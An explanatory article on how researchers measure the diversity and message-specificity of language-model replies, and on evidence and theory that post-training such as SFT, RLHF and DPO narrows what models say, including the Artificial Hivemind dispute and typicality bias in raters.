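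Stasaski and Hearst measured diversity by checking whether replies contradict each other. They used a natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies one sentence as entailing a second, contradicting it or doing neither. They ran it on each pair of replies in both directions, adding 1 for each contradiction, 0 for each neutral result and −1 for each entailment. In their example, someone says they hated wearing hand-me-downs as a child. A set of possible next replies produces two contradictions, three neutral results and one entailment, so its diversity is 2 + 0 − 1 = 1.

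"Close on Mondays" and "Stay open on Mondays" would score well on this measure, as they should. But "Open later on Mondays" and "Bake less on Sunday night" are compatible, so they would probably add nothing, even though a baker would want to hear both. Contradictions can also come from confusion. When Karouzos and colleagues found contradictory answers to questions about values, they could not tell whether the model was expressing several viewpoints or was incoherent. Long replies are also a problem because NLI models are trained on single sentences. Karouzos and colleagues therefore compared sentences in the same position in each reply, which could give the wrong result if two replies make the same points in a different order.

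### Measuring dependence on the message

None of these formulas includes the user's message. A specificity measure has to, and it also has to allow for overlap that would occur with any message. Shekkizhar and Earle (2026), in *Interaction Theater*, did this for comments on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, most of which had no distinctive vocabulary in common with the post above them. They removed stopwords (common words such as "the" and "on") and calculated

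J = content words in both texts / content words in either text.

They then subtracted the average J between the same comment and ten random posts.

If Monday and Mondays count as one word, and similar pairs do too, the content words in the baker's message are Monday, takings, third, Saturday, think and close. The compliments contain none of them, so J is 0. Each Tuesday question has four content words, including Monday and takings, which are also in the message. The message and one question together have eight different content words, so J = 2/8 = 0.25.

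For the baseline, suppose nine of ten random messages share no content words with any of the replies. The tenth is "I start a new job on Monday. What should I wear?" It shares only "Monday" with a Tuesday question, again out of eight words, so its J is 0.125 and the ten messages average 0.0125.

| | Distinct-1 | Overlap with the baker's message | Specificity after subtracting the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
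| Compliments | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday questions | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

If an assistant moved from the second row to the first, its replies would become more diverse but less specific, and a researcher who looked only at distinct-1 would report an improvement.

Word overlap can give empty replies high scores and useful ones low scores. "Monday takings! Great question about closing" shares three of eight content words with the message, so it scores 0.375, higher than the useful questions. "Does that day's revenue cover wages?" scores 0 because it uses different words for the same things. Shekkizhar and Earle therefore repeated the calculation with embeddings, subtracting each comment's average similarity to random posts from its similarity to the actual post. Of the comments with no overlapping content words, 29% turned out to be meaningfully related to their post. Embeddings handle synonyms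 better, but comments can still score well just by staying on topic. "Small shops often have quiet days and busy days" would probably score well, even though it gives the baker no useful information.

Pointwise mutual information, which Li and colleagues used to choose replies, can also measure how specific a model's finished replies are. A compliment that is about equally likely after any message scores about 0, while a question about Tuesday scores high because it is much more likely after the baker's message than after most others. Odd wording can still inflate the score, as it did with Li and colleagues' garbled replies, and a reply that merely copied the message would also score very high.

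A shuffle test measures specificity without using probabilities. A judge, either a person or a program, reads a reply and tries to pick out the message it answers from a group of messages. With ten messages, guessing succeeds 10% of the time, and a judge who saw only the compliments could do no better. The Tuesday questions would be easy to match, unless the other nine messages also came from shopkeepers with poor Monday takings. This is a matching version of the test that Liang and colleagues ran on GPT-4's reviews. Scores reach their maximum quickly, because a single mention of Monday takings lets the judge find the baker's message, whether or not the rest of the reply is useful.

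### Why similarity needs a baseline

Whether an average cosine similarity of 0.75 between an assistant's replies to one prompt is high depends on the comparison. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that replies to unrelated prompts had a median similarity of about 0.11 with the embedding model they used. When two replies answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and to a thief, the median was 0.70 to 0.72. These replies still shared a language, a topic and usually a similar length and chatty style. Exceeding a threshold of 0.7 or 0.8 therefore can't show on its own that a model has run out of ideas. This issue is central to the dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind", a claim that different models have converged on the same answers.

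The baseline of different ideas also has a weakness, because Schaeffer and colleagues built it from replies by language models. If the models share a style, that could raise the similarity even between different ideas. Answers written by people would make a better comparison and would also show how much people repeat one another. Most people would presumably complete "as busy as a ..." with "bee", and writers compared time to a river long before chatbots existed.

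Human-written answers are becoming hard to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdworkers, suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, and did not use the pilot as a baseline.

The right amount of variety also depends on the kind of message. *Pragmatically Appropriate Diversity for Dialogue Evaluation* (2023) reports significantly more varied replies to questions and requests for action than to thanks and goodbyes. If scores are averaged over many kinds of message, two assistants could therefore score differently merely because one received more thanks.

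### How well the scores match human judgement

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) provides the most useful test of diversity measures. Crowdworkers wrote five replies to the same text, making the content as varied as possible. They then picked one of their replies and rephrased it five times, keeping the meaning the same. For the prompt "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", one of the rephrased sets included "Not much" and "It was pretty dull". A good measure of content diversity should distinguish the two kinds of set. Tevet and Berant collected 200 sets for each of three tasks and calculated the rank correlation between each measure's scores and the kind of set.

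| Measure | Story endings | Replies to Reddit comments | Completions of a three-word prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Mean pairwise embedding distance | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Ratings by other crowdworkers | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

There are only two kinds of set, so a measure that gives every set a different score can reach at most about 0.87. People came close to this maximum on story endings. Embeddings did much better than word counts but worse than people on every task, though they nearly matched people on Reddit replies. With a well-chosen cut-off, distinct-n sorted 67% of the Reddit sets correctly, compared with 79% for embeddings, 81% for people and 50% for guessing.

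Embeddings succeeded partly because of differences in wording. Tevet and Berant built a harder collection in which distinct-n carried no information about content, and every neural measure did substantially worse on it. On its Reddit replies, the best neural measure scored 0.6, while people scored 0.7.

Stasaski and Hearst ran their NLI measure on the same Reddit sets. It reached 0.59, or 0.62 when they weighted each judgement by the model's confidence, but the confidence intervals overlapped those for embeddings and people. The result depended mostly on entailments. The more entailments a set contained, the less diverse people found it (−0.65), while the number of neutral pairs had almost no relation to their ratings (−0.08).

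When Tevet and Berant had a model write replies to Reddit comments at different temperatures, distinct-n, which is based on word counts, tracked the temperature better than people's ratings did (0.89 against 0.81). They concluded that temperature mostly changes the form of the text, so success in this test is weak evidence that a measure can detect new ideas.

Human ratings of diversity can also be unreliable. In pilot studies, people gave low diversity ratings to varied but badly written sets, so Tevet and Berant had crowdworkers rate quality first, then told them to ignore it when rating diversity. The pilot raters also struggled with more than ten replies at a time. When crowdworkers were asked to judge only variety of form, their ratings of the Reddit sets still reflected the content.

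Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) later tested 21 embedding measures in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* and advise against using mean pairwise distance. They used collections of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences and varied the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread across them and how far apart the topics were. In the baker's case, these would be the number of different suggestions, how often each one appears and how much they differ. Mean pairwise distance did worse than several alternatives on all three properties. Averaged over the three, the Vendi score had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the true order, and Graph Entropy, which summarises a network built from the embeddings, had 0.88. No measure responded to only one of the properties, and changing the embedding model could turn a weak result into a strong one.

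These results conflict with Tevet and Berant's less than they seem to. Su and colleagues compared large collections by topic, without asking people how diverse they were, whereas Tevet and Berant asked whether five short replies said the same thing. Tevet and Berant's task is much closer to sampling an assistant a few times, but neither study covers the long replies that assistants usually write. Another option is to train a model on human judgements of whether two answers are equivalent. Schaeffer and colleagues cite one such classifier, from the NoveltyBench benchmark, which correctly ranks an equivalent pair against a distinct pair 81% of the time.

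There is less evidence for the specificity measures. Shekkizhar and Earle had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate how directly 2,000 comments responded to their posts. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.56 with word overlap and 0.59 with the embedding version of specificity. A second Claude model rated 200 of the comments, and its ratings correlated with the first model's at 0.62, so the simple formulas agreed with the first model almost as well as the second model did. But the researchers had deliberately included many comments with high and negative specificity, which probably raised the correlations, and they did not check the ratings against people's.

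## Evidence that post-training narrows what models say

The blog post *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) gave an early account of mode collapse in language models. Its author, who writes as janus and worked at the AI safety company Conjecture, compared davinci, an OpenAI base model, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions.

When janus asked "Are bugs real?", the base model's answers varied widely. The post-trained model almost always replied that there is no one answer to this question, and it often gave the next token a probability above 99%. It used nearly the same template for "Are AIs real?" The reply was generic as well as repetitive, since it would fit almost any question about whether something exists.

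Janus also rewrote replies partway through to see how the model would continue them. In one case, the new text said that some people believe in bugs because they mistake shadows for substance. The model continued from that text but still ended with the same sentence, word for word, which left each individual to decide whether bugs are real.

A higher temperature didn't fix this. At 1.4 the replies hardly changed, and at 1.9 they soon turned into nonsense. If one token has a 99% probability and its only rival has 1%, a temperature of 1.4 changes the split to about 96 to 4, and 1.9 changes it to about 92 to 8. A real model has tens of thousands of rival tokens, most of them absurd in context, and at 1.9 their combined probability is enough to derail a sentence.

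The post's original title attributed mode collapse to RLHF, and its main example was text-davinci-002. Janus later learned from several sources that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF on that model, and added a correction. OpenAI had instead used supervised fine-tuning on highly rated samples. Human judgements still shaped the model by determining which examples it learned from, but there was no reinforcement learning against a reward model.

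A second post from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, repeated some of the tests on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. Text-davinci-002 had strongly favoured 97 when janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, but the RLHF model did not. Across four such prompts, the base model was not consistently less certain than the two trained models. The post's author argued that this made sense because the KL penalty keeps an RLHF model close to its starting point, while ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty.

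A commenter who had used both models for poetry disagreed. In their experience, text-davinci-003 wrote far more uniform poems than text-davinci-002, and the test couldn't detect this because it measured only the model's uncertainty about the next token. A model could have many ways to continue each sentence of a story and still end every story with a wedding party, as one RLHF model reportedly did. The post's author replied that they hadn't meant to say the mode-collapse results were wrong. They had also added a note that OpenAI's GPT-4 report showed lower uncertainty after RLHF. The exchange didn't settle the cause, partly because OpenAI had published little about how it trained these models.

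### RLHF compared with supervised fine-tuning

Kirk and colleagues avoided that problem by training their own models to summarise Reddit posts. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta with seven billion parameters, on example summaries. They then trained the result further with RLHF, using the comparisons Stiennon and colleagues had collected. Each model wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at a temperature of 1.

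After RLHF, the 16 summaries of a post were much less diverse in both wording and meaning than after SFT, though the contradiction-based measure of diversity showed no meaningful difference. Kirk and colleagues found the same pattern in a second family of models, at five sizes. When GPT-4 judged quality, the RLHF summaries beat the reference summaries more often than the SFT summaries did.

Kirk and colleagues found that increasing the weight of the KL penalty made the model's summaries worse and less diverse. This counts against the argument that the penalty protects diversity by keeping the model near its more varied starting point, because a heavier penalty should then have restored some of the variety.

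These results are clear only for short summaries. Kirk and colleagues also ran initial diversity tests on models trained to follow instructions, which are closer to chat assistants, and found no meaningful differences between SFT and RLHF. They suspected that their measures didn't suit long outputs, and RLHF models tend to write longer ones. Their diversity comparison also left out the base model, so it couldn't show how much variety SFT had already removed.

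### Following one model through each stage

Karouzos and colleagues studied Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, because its developers released the training data and a copy of the model after every stage. They began with the base model and examined 13 copies, each with seven billion parameters, from three lines of training that share that base.

The Think line learns to write out its reasoning before it answers. Its SFT stage used about 2.3 million examples, all written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. It then went through DPO on about 200,000 pairs, followed by reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. The Instruct line answers directly. It started from the Think model after SFT, then had its own SFT on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. DPO and the same kind of reinforcement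 learning followed. The six RL-Zero models had only reinforcement learning, applied directly to the base model.

Karouzos and colleagues gave the models prompts from 15 tasks, including summaries, code, maths, stories and questions about contested values. They sampled 16 replies to each prompt and deleted any written-out reasoning to compare only the final answers. The table shows how much semantic diversity, measured as mean pairwise embedding distance, each stage added or removed. The figures are percentages of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

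| Line of training | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

On the Vendi score, 16 replies from the base model were as diverse as about 3.4 completely different replies, and 16 from either finished assistant were as diverse as about 1.8. The score is 1 when all replies are identical, so the assistants had about a third of the base model's diversity above that minimum.

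Preference tuning can't be the whole explanation, because the Think model had already lost 62% of the base model's diversity before preference tuning began. SFT alone doesn't explain the loss either, because the Instruct line started its SFT stage with 38% of the base model's diversity and finished with 62%. SFT lowered diversity in one case and raised it in the other, and the most obvious difference was in the training examples. A model trained to imitate two teachers can become about as narrow as they are, while examples from more sources give it more kinds of answer to imitate.

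This comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of drawing training data from more sources. The Instruct examples also left out the reasoning, covered additional tasks such as calling software tools, and were used to retrain a model that had already narrowed. Any of these differences could have contributed to the recovery. A cleaner test would train two copies of the base model on the same prompts, using two teachers for one copy and ten for the other. Karouzos and colleagues list direct tests of the data as future work.

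DPO had a much larger effect on Instruct than on Think. It removed 23 of the 62 points that Instruct had left, or 37%, but only 4 of Think's 38, or about 11%. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the earlier training stage caused this difference. DPO learns from the contrast between a chosen and a rejected reply. If a model already concentrates on one kind of answer, both replies are close to it, and DPO has little contrast to learn from. Instruct and Think were also trained on somewhat different preference pairs, which may have contributed.

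It is unsurprising that RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's diversity, because reinforcement learning alone had not improved the model much, at least on GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. The RL-Zero models solved between 50% and 61% of the problems, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. The effect on diversity varied with the reward. The RL-Zero model trained to satisfy checkable instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity, while the one trained to write working code kept 88%. We can learn little about RLHF from these results, because the rewards came from programs rather than from people's preferences.

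Karouzos and colleagues tested whether reasoning before answering also contributes to the uniformity, since the reasoning might steer every attempt to the same conclusion. They gave the Think models an empty block of reasoning, so that the models had to answer at once. Accuracy fell by 18% on GSM8K and 32% on a set of geometry problems, but the answers stayed almost exactly as uniform, though stories became slightly more varied. The narrowing was therefore part of the model itself and did not depend on reasoning before each answer.

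### More varied words in more similar stories

In story writing, counting distinct words can give a misleading picture of diversity. The base model's stories scored 0.23 on EAD, a length-corrected count of distinct words and phrases, and the finished Think model's scored 0.80, but semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20 over the same training. The Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different stories in a set, fell from 6.9 to about 2.6 for 16 stories.

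The base model may have scored low for wording because of the sampling temperature. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at 0.6 to keep the comparison equal, although the recommended setting for this base model is 1.0. At low temperatures, base models often get stuck repeating the same few sentences, as the second Conjecture post also found. If this model's stories contained such loops, a model that avoided them would appear to have a much richer vocabulary. The low temperature probably also made the base model's stories more similar in meaning, in which case the true loss of semantic diversity is larger than reported.

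GPT-4.1 mini preferred the two finished assistants' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. An assistant is therefore the better choice for someone who wants one story. The loss of variety matters to someone who asks for ten ideas, or to a magazine that receives stories from a thousand people who all used the same model.

In the Think line, semantic diversity fell most sharply on two datasets. It fell by 78% on PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial topics, and by 79% on TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed to elicit common misconceptions.

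### How much of the loss is bad answers

A base model's replies differ partly because many of them are wrong. There are more ways to get a sum wrong than to get it right, so when a model stops making mistakes, its replies also become less diverse, and that loss is harmless. Karouzos and colleagues cite two earlier papers that suggest this. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula and colleagues, 2025) found that preference-tuned models kept more diversity among their high-quality outputs. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2025) represents the view that the apparent collapse is just quality control.

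Karouzos and colleagues checked how much of the diversity loss in their own results came from removing mistakes. On six tasks where a program can mark the answers, they measured diversity among all 16 replies and then among only the correct ones. Suppose training lowered the first figure from 0.30 to 0.12 and the second from 0.20 to 0.10. Diversity would fall by 0.18 overall and by 0.10 among correct replies, so 56% of the loss would be real narrowing and the rest would come from removing mistakes.

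| Task | Share of the loss that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable requirements (IFEval) | 83% |
| Maths (three collections) | 57–64% |
| Short programming problems (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programming functions (HumanEval) | under 10% |

Removing mistakes explains most of the loss of diversity on the two programming tasks, but less than half on maths and very little on instructions. Quality control therefore does not fully explain diversity collapse in general. However, the overall loss of about two thirds overstates the damage done by post-training, because part of that loss comes from removing mistakes.

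The narrowing among correct answers makes it less useful to sample a model repeatedly and take the most frequent answer, a common way to improve accuracy. With 16 samples per question, this method raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K by 24% and the Think model's by only 0.4%. Think had less room to improve, since it was already right 93% of the time, but its solutions were also nearly identical, so the extra samples added little information. On TruthfulQA, taking the most frequent answer made every model less accurate, because the models often repeated the same misconception across samples.

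This analysis can't be extended to advice, because questions like whether the baker should close on Mondays have no known correct answer. A judge can still compare replies, and on PRISM, GPT-4.1 mini rated both assistants' replies above the base model's more than 80% of the time. But these comparisons don't show whether the views that disappeared were mistaken, badly expressed, or simply less common.

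### Do different assistants give the same answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that different models have converged on the same ideas, so asking another company's model for a second opinion often fails. If one assistant has only one answer to the baker's question, its competitors may well give the same one.

Jiang and colleagues collected about 26,000 open-ended questions and requests from real conversations with chatbots, and chose 100 for their main tests. These included requests for a motto, a joke about May the 4th and a tip for a disorganised teacher. More than 70 models answered each one 50 times, at a temperature of 1. They then calculated the average cosine similarity of each model's 50 replies to the same request. This average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, while replies to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2.

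The average similarity between replies from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. It was 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and a version of GPT-4o, which come from companies in China and the United States. When asked to describe a range of slim iPhone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models, both from Alibaba, wrote the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

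Jiang and colleagues also looked for groups of nearly identical replies. For each request, they pooled 1,250 replies from 25 models and picked out the 50 that were most alike. Those 50 came from about eight different models on average, whereas they would all have come from one model if every model had its own distinctive answer.

Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed this evidence using replies that Jiang and colleagues had shared from 43 of the original models. Their main objection is that unrelated requests are too easy a baseline. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs of replies that answered the same request with different ideas also exceeded 0.8, depending on whether a language model or a clustering program was used to identify different ideas.

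Those figures weaken the original result but do not overturn it. Schaeffer and colleagues used a comparison set of replies sampled with a method meant to increase variety, and 61.2% of all pairs in that set had a similarity above 0.8. That is 1.9 or 3.1 times the rate for pairs expressing different ideas, depending on the method used to sort them. So the models did repeat ideas, but much of the similarity came from answering the same request in the same kind of prose.

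The count of eight models has a similar problem. If replies did not differ by model, 50 replies drawn at random from the pool would come from about 22 of the 25 models. Eight is much closer to one than to 22, so the models remained fairly distinguishable. Nobody knows what the figure would be for 25 people who each wrote 50 replies.

Their dispute about metaphors for time is more revealing because it doesn't depend on embeddings. Jiang and colleagues reported that 25 models' metaphors formed just two groups, one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each reply compared time to. Of the 2,150 replies Jiang and colleagues had shared, 90.2% compared time to a river, 4.5% to a thief and 3.3% to some form of weaving. Of 750 new replies from 15 more recent models, 80.5% compared it to a river.

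The description of two groups was wrong, but the correction hardly makes the models look more imaginative, because one answer was dominant and the others were rare. Some of the variation came from replies that listed several metaphors instead of giving one. Among the replies that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river. Time was also a favourable example for the original argument, because it was one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

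Without a collection of human answers, we also can't tell whether 80% or 90% is an unusually high share for the river. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the published evidence doesn't settle whether the hivemind is real, though they don't claim that models are diverse. The newer models they tested, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, were about as repetitive as the original ones, with an average similarity of 0.805 between one model's replies to the same request.

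Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast between rivers and weavers may be too simple, and that embeddings may miss some kinds of creative variation. They also tested no base models, which is a larger limitation for judging what post-training does. They leave that to future work, along with separating the effects of SFT, RLHF and other methods. Models from different companies train on much of the same web text, and some train on one another's output. Either could make them alike, so their similarity alone is weak evidence that preference tuning is the cause. Much stronger evidence that post-training narrows what models say comes from Kirk and colleagues and from Karouzos and colleagues, who compared the same model before and after a stage of training.

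### Chatbots compared with web search

A study led by Dustin Wright compared what language models say about a topic with what a basic Google search turns up, according to the University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026). The team tested 27 models on 155 topics, from nuclear weapons and marriage to the Falklands War and K-pop. They used 200 differently worded prompts per topic, based on questions from real users, and broke all the replies down into about 70 million individual claims.

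Every model gave less varied information than the search did. The most varied, OpenAI's GPT-5, fell short by at least 18.7%. A shared chatty style can make two replies look alike when researchers compare embeddings, but it shouldn't here because the study counts claims. The questions were ordinary factual ones, where people might not expect a narrow range of answers to be a problem.

Web search is a demanding comparison, however, because a page of results gathers text from many authors with different knowledge and reasons for writing, while each model is closer to a single author. The comparison is fair for judging what people could learn when they replace a search with a chatbot, though many people who search read only one or two results. It is a less fair test of whether a model is narrower than a person. Like the hivemind study, the comparison also can't separate the effect of post-training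 from that of the text the models first learned from.

### Narrow replies can still be specific

Some of these studies' results suggest that a model can become much narrower without becoming much more generic, although none of the studies was designed to measure whether a reply depends on the message it answers.

The maths problems are the simplest example of replies that are similar to each other but still specific to the prompt. On GSM8K, the 16 solutions from a finished Olmo assistant were only about as varied as 1.3 distinct solutions. But a correct solution to a problem about apples uses that problem's numbers and would be useless for a problem about trains. Similarly, the repeated phrases about iPhone cases may be tired, but they are recognisably about iPhone cases.

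Kirk and colleagues provide better evidence, because they measured diversity in the same models both among summaries of one post and across summaries of different posts. Compared with SFT, RLHF greatly reduced the differences between 16 summaries of one post, so the model had largely settled on one way to summarise each post. The gap in diversity between RLHF and SFT was much smaller when they compared single summaries of 500 different posts.

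Diversity across posts still fell slightly after RLHF, which Kirk and colleagues interpret as a sign that RLHF pulls replies towards a common style whatever the input. But when they sampled 16 summaries from the SFT model and kept the one the reward model scored highest, diversity across posts was as high as before or higher. The reward model's preferences alone therefore couldn't account for the drop, and something about the reinforcement learning must have contributed.

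The chat models in the hivemind dispute show even less sign of giving a stock answer to every request. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to different requests and found an average similarity of 0.111 when the same model wrote both and 0.109 when two different models did. If each model had a stock answer, its answers to different requests should have resembled one another much more than they resembled another model's.

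These measures would miss much of what users complain about. Embeddings depend heavily on topic, so a compliment followed by a vague sentence about opening hours would look quite different from one followed by a vague sentence about nursing courses. Summaries are also an easy case, because a summary that doesn't draw on the post fails completely, whereas a reply to the baker can consist entirely of encouragement and still seem acceptable. The two faults can also occur together. When asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 gave the same answer on nearly every attempt, and it used almost the same words to answer a different question.

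## Why preference tuning favours the typical answer

Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF made a model's summaries of the same post more alike than SFT had. This could happen even with a flawless reward model and a perfect training run, because the model that maximises RLHF's objective often produces a much narrower range of text than the model that training started from. Researchers disagree about how much of the narrowing comes from this objective and how much from raters who like familiar text. Some blame the way reinforcement learning updates a model during training.

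### The best solution under a KL penalty

For a message x, RLHF looks for the reply probabilities π(y | x) that maximise the average reward minus the KL penalty:

Σ π(y | x) {r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]}.

The sum runs over every possible reply y. To find the maximum, define a new set of probabilities:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

As before, π₀ is the reference model (many papers write π_ref), r is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty. Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all replies, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging the definition gives r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x). Putting this in place of the reward turns the objective into

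β log Z(x) − β Σ π(y | x) log[π(y | x) / π*(y | x)].

Training can't change β log Z(x), which depends only on the reference model and the rewards. The remaining sum is the KL divergence between π and π*, which is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The objective is therefore highest when the trained model is exactly π*. Papers usually leave out Z(x) and write

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β),

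where ∝ means "is proportional to". Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, compare this to updating a belief: the reference model supplies the starting belief about what to say, and the reward is the evidence. DPO has the same optimum.

Dividing the formula for reply A by the formula for reply B removes Z(x):

π*(A | x) / π*(B | x) = [π₀(A | x) / π₀(B | x)] × exp[(r(x, A) − r(x, B))/β].

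The reward gap is divided by β inside an exponential, so a small β magnifies its effect. Suppose A and B are equally likely under the reference model and A scores 0.1 points higher, so raters would choose it 52.5% of the time. If these were the only two replies, the best solution would divide the probability as follows.

| β | A's odds against B | Share of replies that are A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 52.5% |
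| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 0.05 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.01 | 22,000 to 1 | 99.995% |
| 0.001 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ to 1 | effectively 100% |

The value 0.001 comes from *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025), which describes it as commonly used. At that setting, a difference that raters could barely detect determines what the model writes every time.

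*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, since every reply possible under the reference model keeps some probability. Each reply does keep some probability, but it can be so small, such as one in 10⁴³, that the reply will never appear in practice.

### Raters who like familiar text

The formula so far does not favour typical answers over unusual ones of equal quality. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this preference comes from the raters. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure, and to judge easily processed text as truer and better. The paper calls the resulting preference for conventional replies typicality bias.

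They measure how typical a reply is by its log-probability under a base model, and split the reward into two parts:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π₀(y | x).

Here r_true is how good the reply really is, and α is the strength of the bias. (Their version also has a noise term, which is the same for every reply to a message and so cancels out.) Since exp[(α/β) log π₀] equals π₀^(α/β), the best solution becomes

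π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(x, y)/β).

When α is positive, the exponent on the reference probabilities exceeds 1, which shifts probability from unlikely replies to likely ones. Suppose someone asks for a joke about coffee and the reference model can produce three equally funny ones. If α is twice β, the exponent on each joke's reference probability is 3.

| Joke | Reference probability | Cubed | Probability after training |
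|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.216 | 0.885 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.111 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.004 |

Joke C falls from one reply in ten to one in 244, although nobody thinks it is worse. A more accurate reward model wouldn't prevent this, because it would reproduce the raters' bias more faithfully. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that collecting more comparisons wouldn't prevent it either.

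### Evidence for typicality bias

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people gave each reply separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of replies that answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings, then checked whether the more typical reply in each pair was rated more helpful. They measured typicality with two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5.

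The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, each with a standard error of 0.07. Moving from one standard deviation below average typicality to one above raised a reply's predicted chance of winning by 17 to 19 percentage points, or from about 41% to about 59%. When Zhang and colleagues used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, the estimates of α fell to between 0.46 and 0.49.

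The statistical link is strong, but two equally correct replies can still differ in quality. One might be better organised, more complete or free of awkward phrasing, and a base model would probably give awkward phrasing a low probability too. The estimate of α includes any such difference as bias. A stricter test would give raters two versions of a reply that make the same points equally clearly, one in familiar words and one in less familiar ones.

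Zhang and colleagues also tried four other datasets. Most of these had no separate correctness ratings, so they counted how often the preferred reply was also the more likely one under a base model. The rate ranged from 51.6% to 61.7% across the datasets and five smaller base models, compared with 50% by chance. The lowest figures came from the summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected. GPT-4 made the judgements in UltraFeedback, another of the datasets, and the link was just as clear there. Repeated exposure can't explain GPT-4's choices in the way it might explain a person's. GPT-4 may have learned the preference from people, or the more typical replies may often have been better.

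### The link to a lower temperature

When the true rewards are equal, typicality bias has the same effect as sampling whole replies at a lower temperature. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results, so an exponent of 3 corresponds to a temperature of one third.

Assistants normally apply temperature to one token at a time, which can produce a different result from applying it to whole replies. Suppose a model starts 40% of its replies to the baker with "Close" and always finishes them the same way. It starts the other 60% with "Try" and then gives one of six equally likely suggestions, so each complete "Try" reply has a probability of 10%. At a token temperature of one third, 77% of the replies would begin with "Try". Cubing the probabilities of whole replies and rescaling them to add up to 100% would instead give the "Close" reply a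 probability of 91%.

Beam search also favoured typical replies in early dialogue systems. Suppose "I don't know" has a probability of 2% and 98 other answers have 1% each. Cubing each probability and rescaling them to total 100% raises "I don't know" to 7.5%, and using an exponent of 10 raises it to 91%. Always choosing the most likely reply is equivalent to using an infinite exponent. Unlike beam search, preference tuning changes the model's own probabilities to favour typical replies.

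The size of the effect depends heavily on reply length. The formula uses the log-probability of a whole reply, but Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token. For replies of n tokens, a per-token estimate of 0.57 corresponds to an α of 0.57/n in the formula. This conversion is rough and is valid only if the HelpSteer estimate holds at any length.

| Reply length | Equivalent temperature at β = 0.05 | Equivalent temperature at β = 0.001 |
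|---|---|---|
| 15 tokens, such as a short joke | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| 300 tokens, such as a page of advice | 0.96 | 0.34 |

At β = 0.05, the measured bias would noticeably narrow the range of a model's jokes but hardly affect a page of advice. The bias could still be a major cause of repetitive advice if developers use a much weaker penalty. The calculation treats the base model and the reference model as the same, as Zhang and colleagues do, but the reference is usually the SFT model, whose most likely reply may differ from the base model's.

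### Typical for one message

Typicality bias explains low output diversity better than it explains generic replies. The formula uses π₀(y | x), the probability of reply y to message x, so training should favour whatever is typical for that particular message. Zhang and colleagues also say that different prompts collapse to different modes, and their prompting remedy relies on this. In their example, a model asked five times for a coffee joke answers each time with one about coffee filing a police report because it "got mugged". The joke is repetitive but not generic, since it would be useless to someone who wanted a joke about trains.

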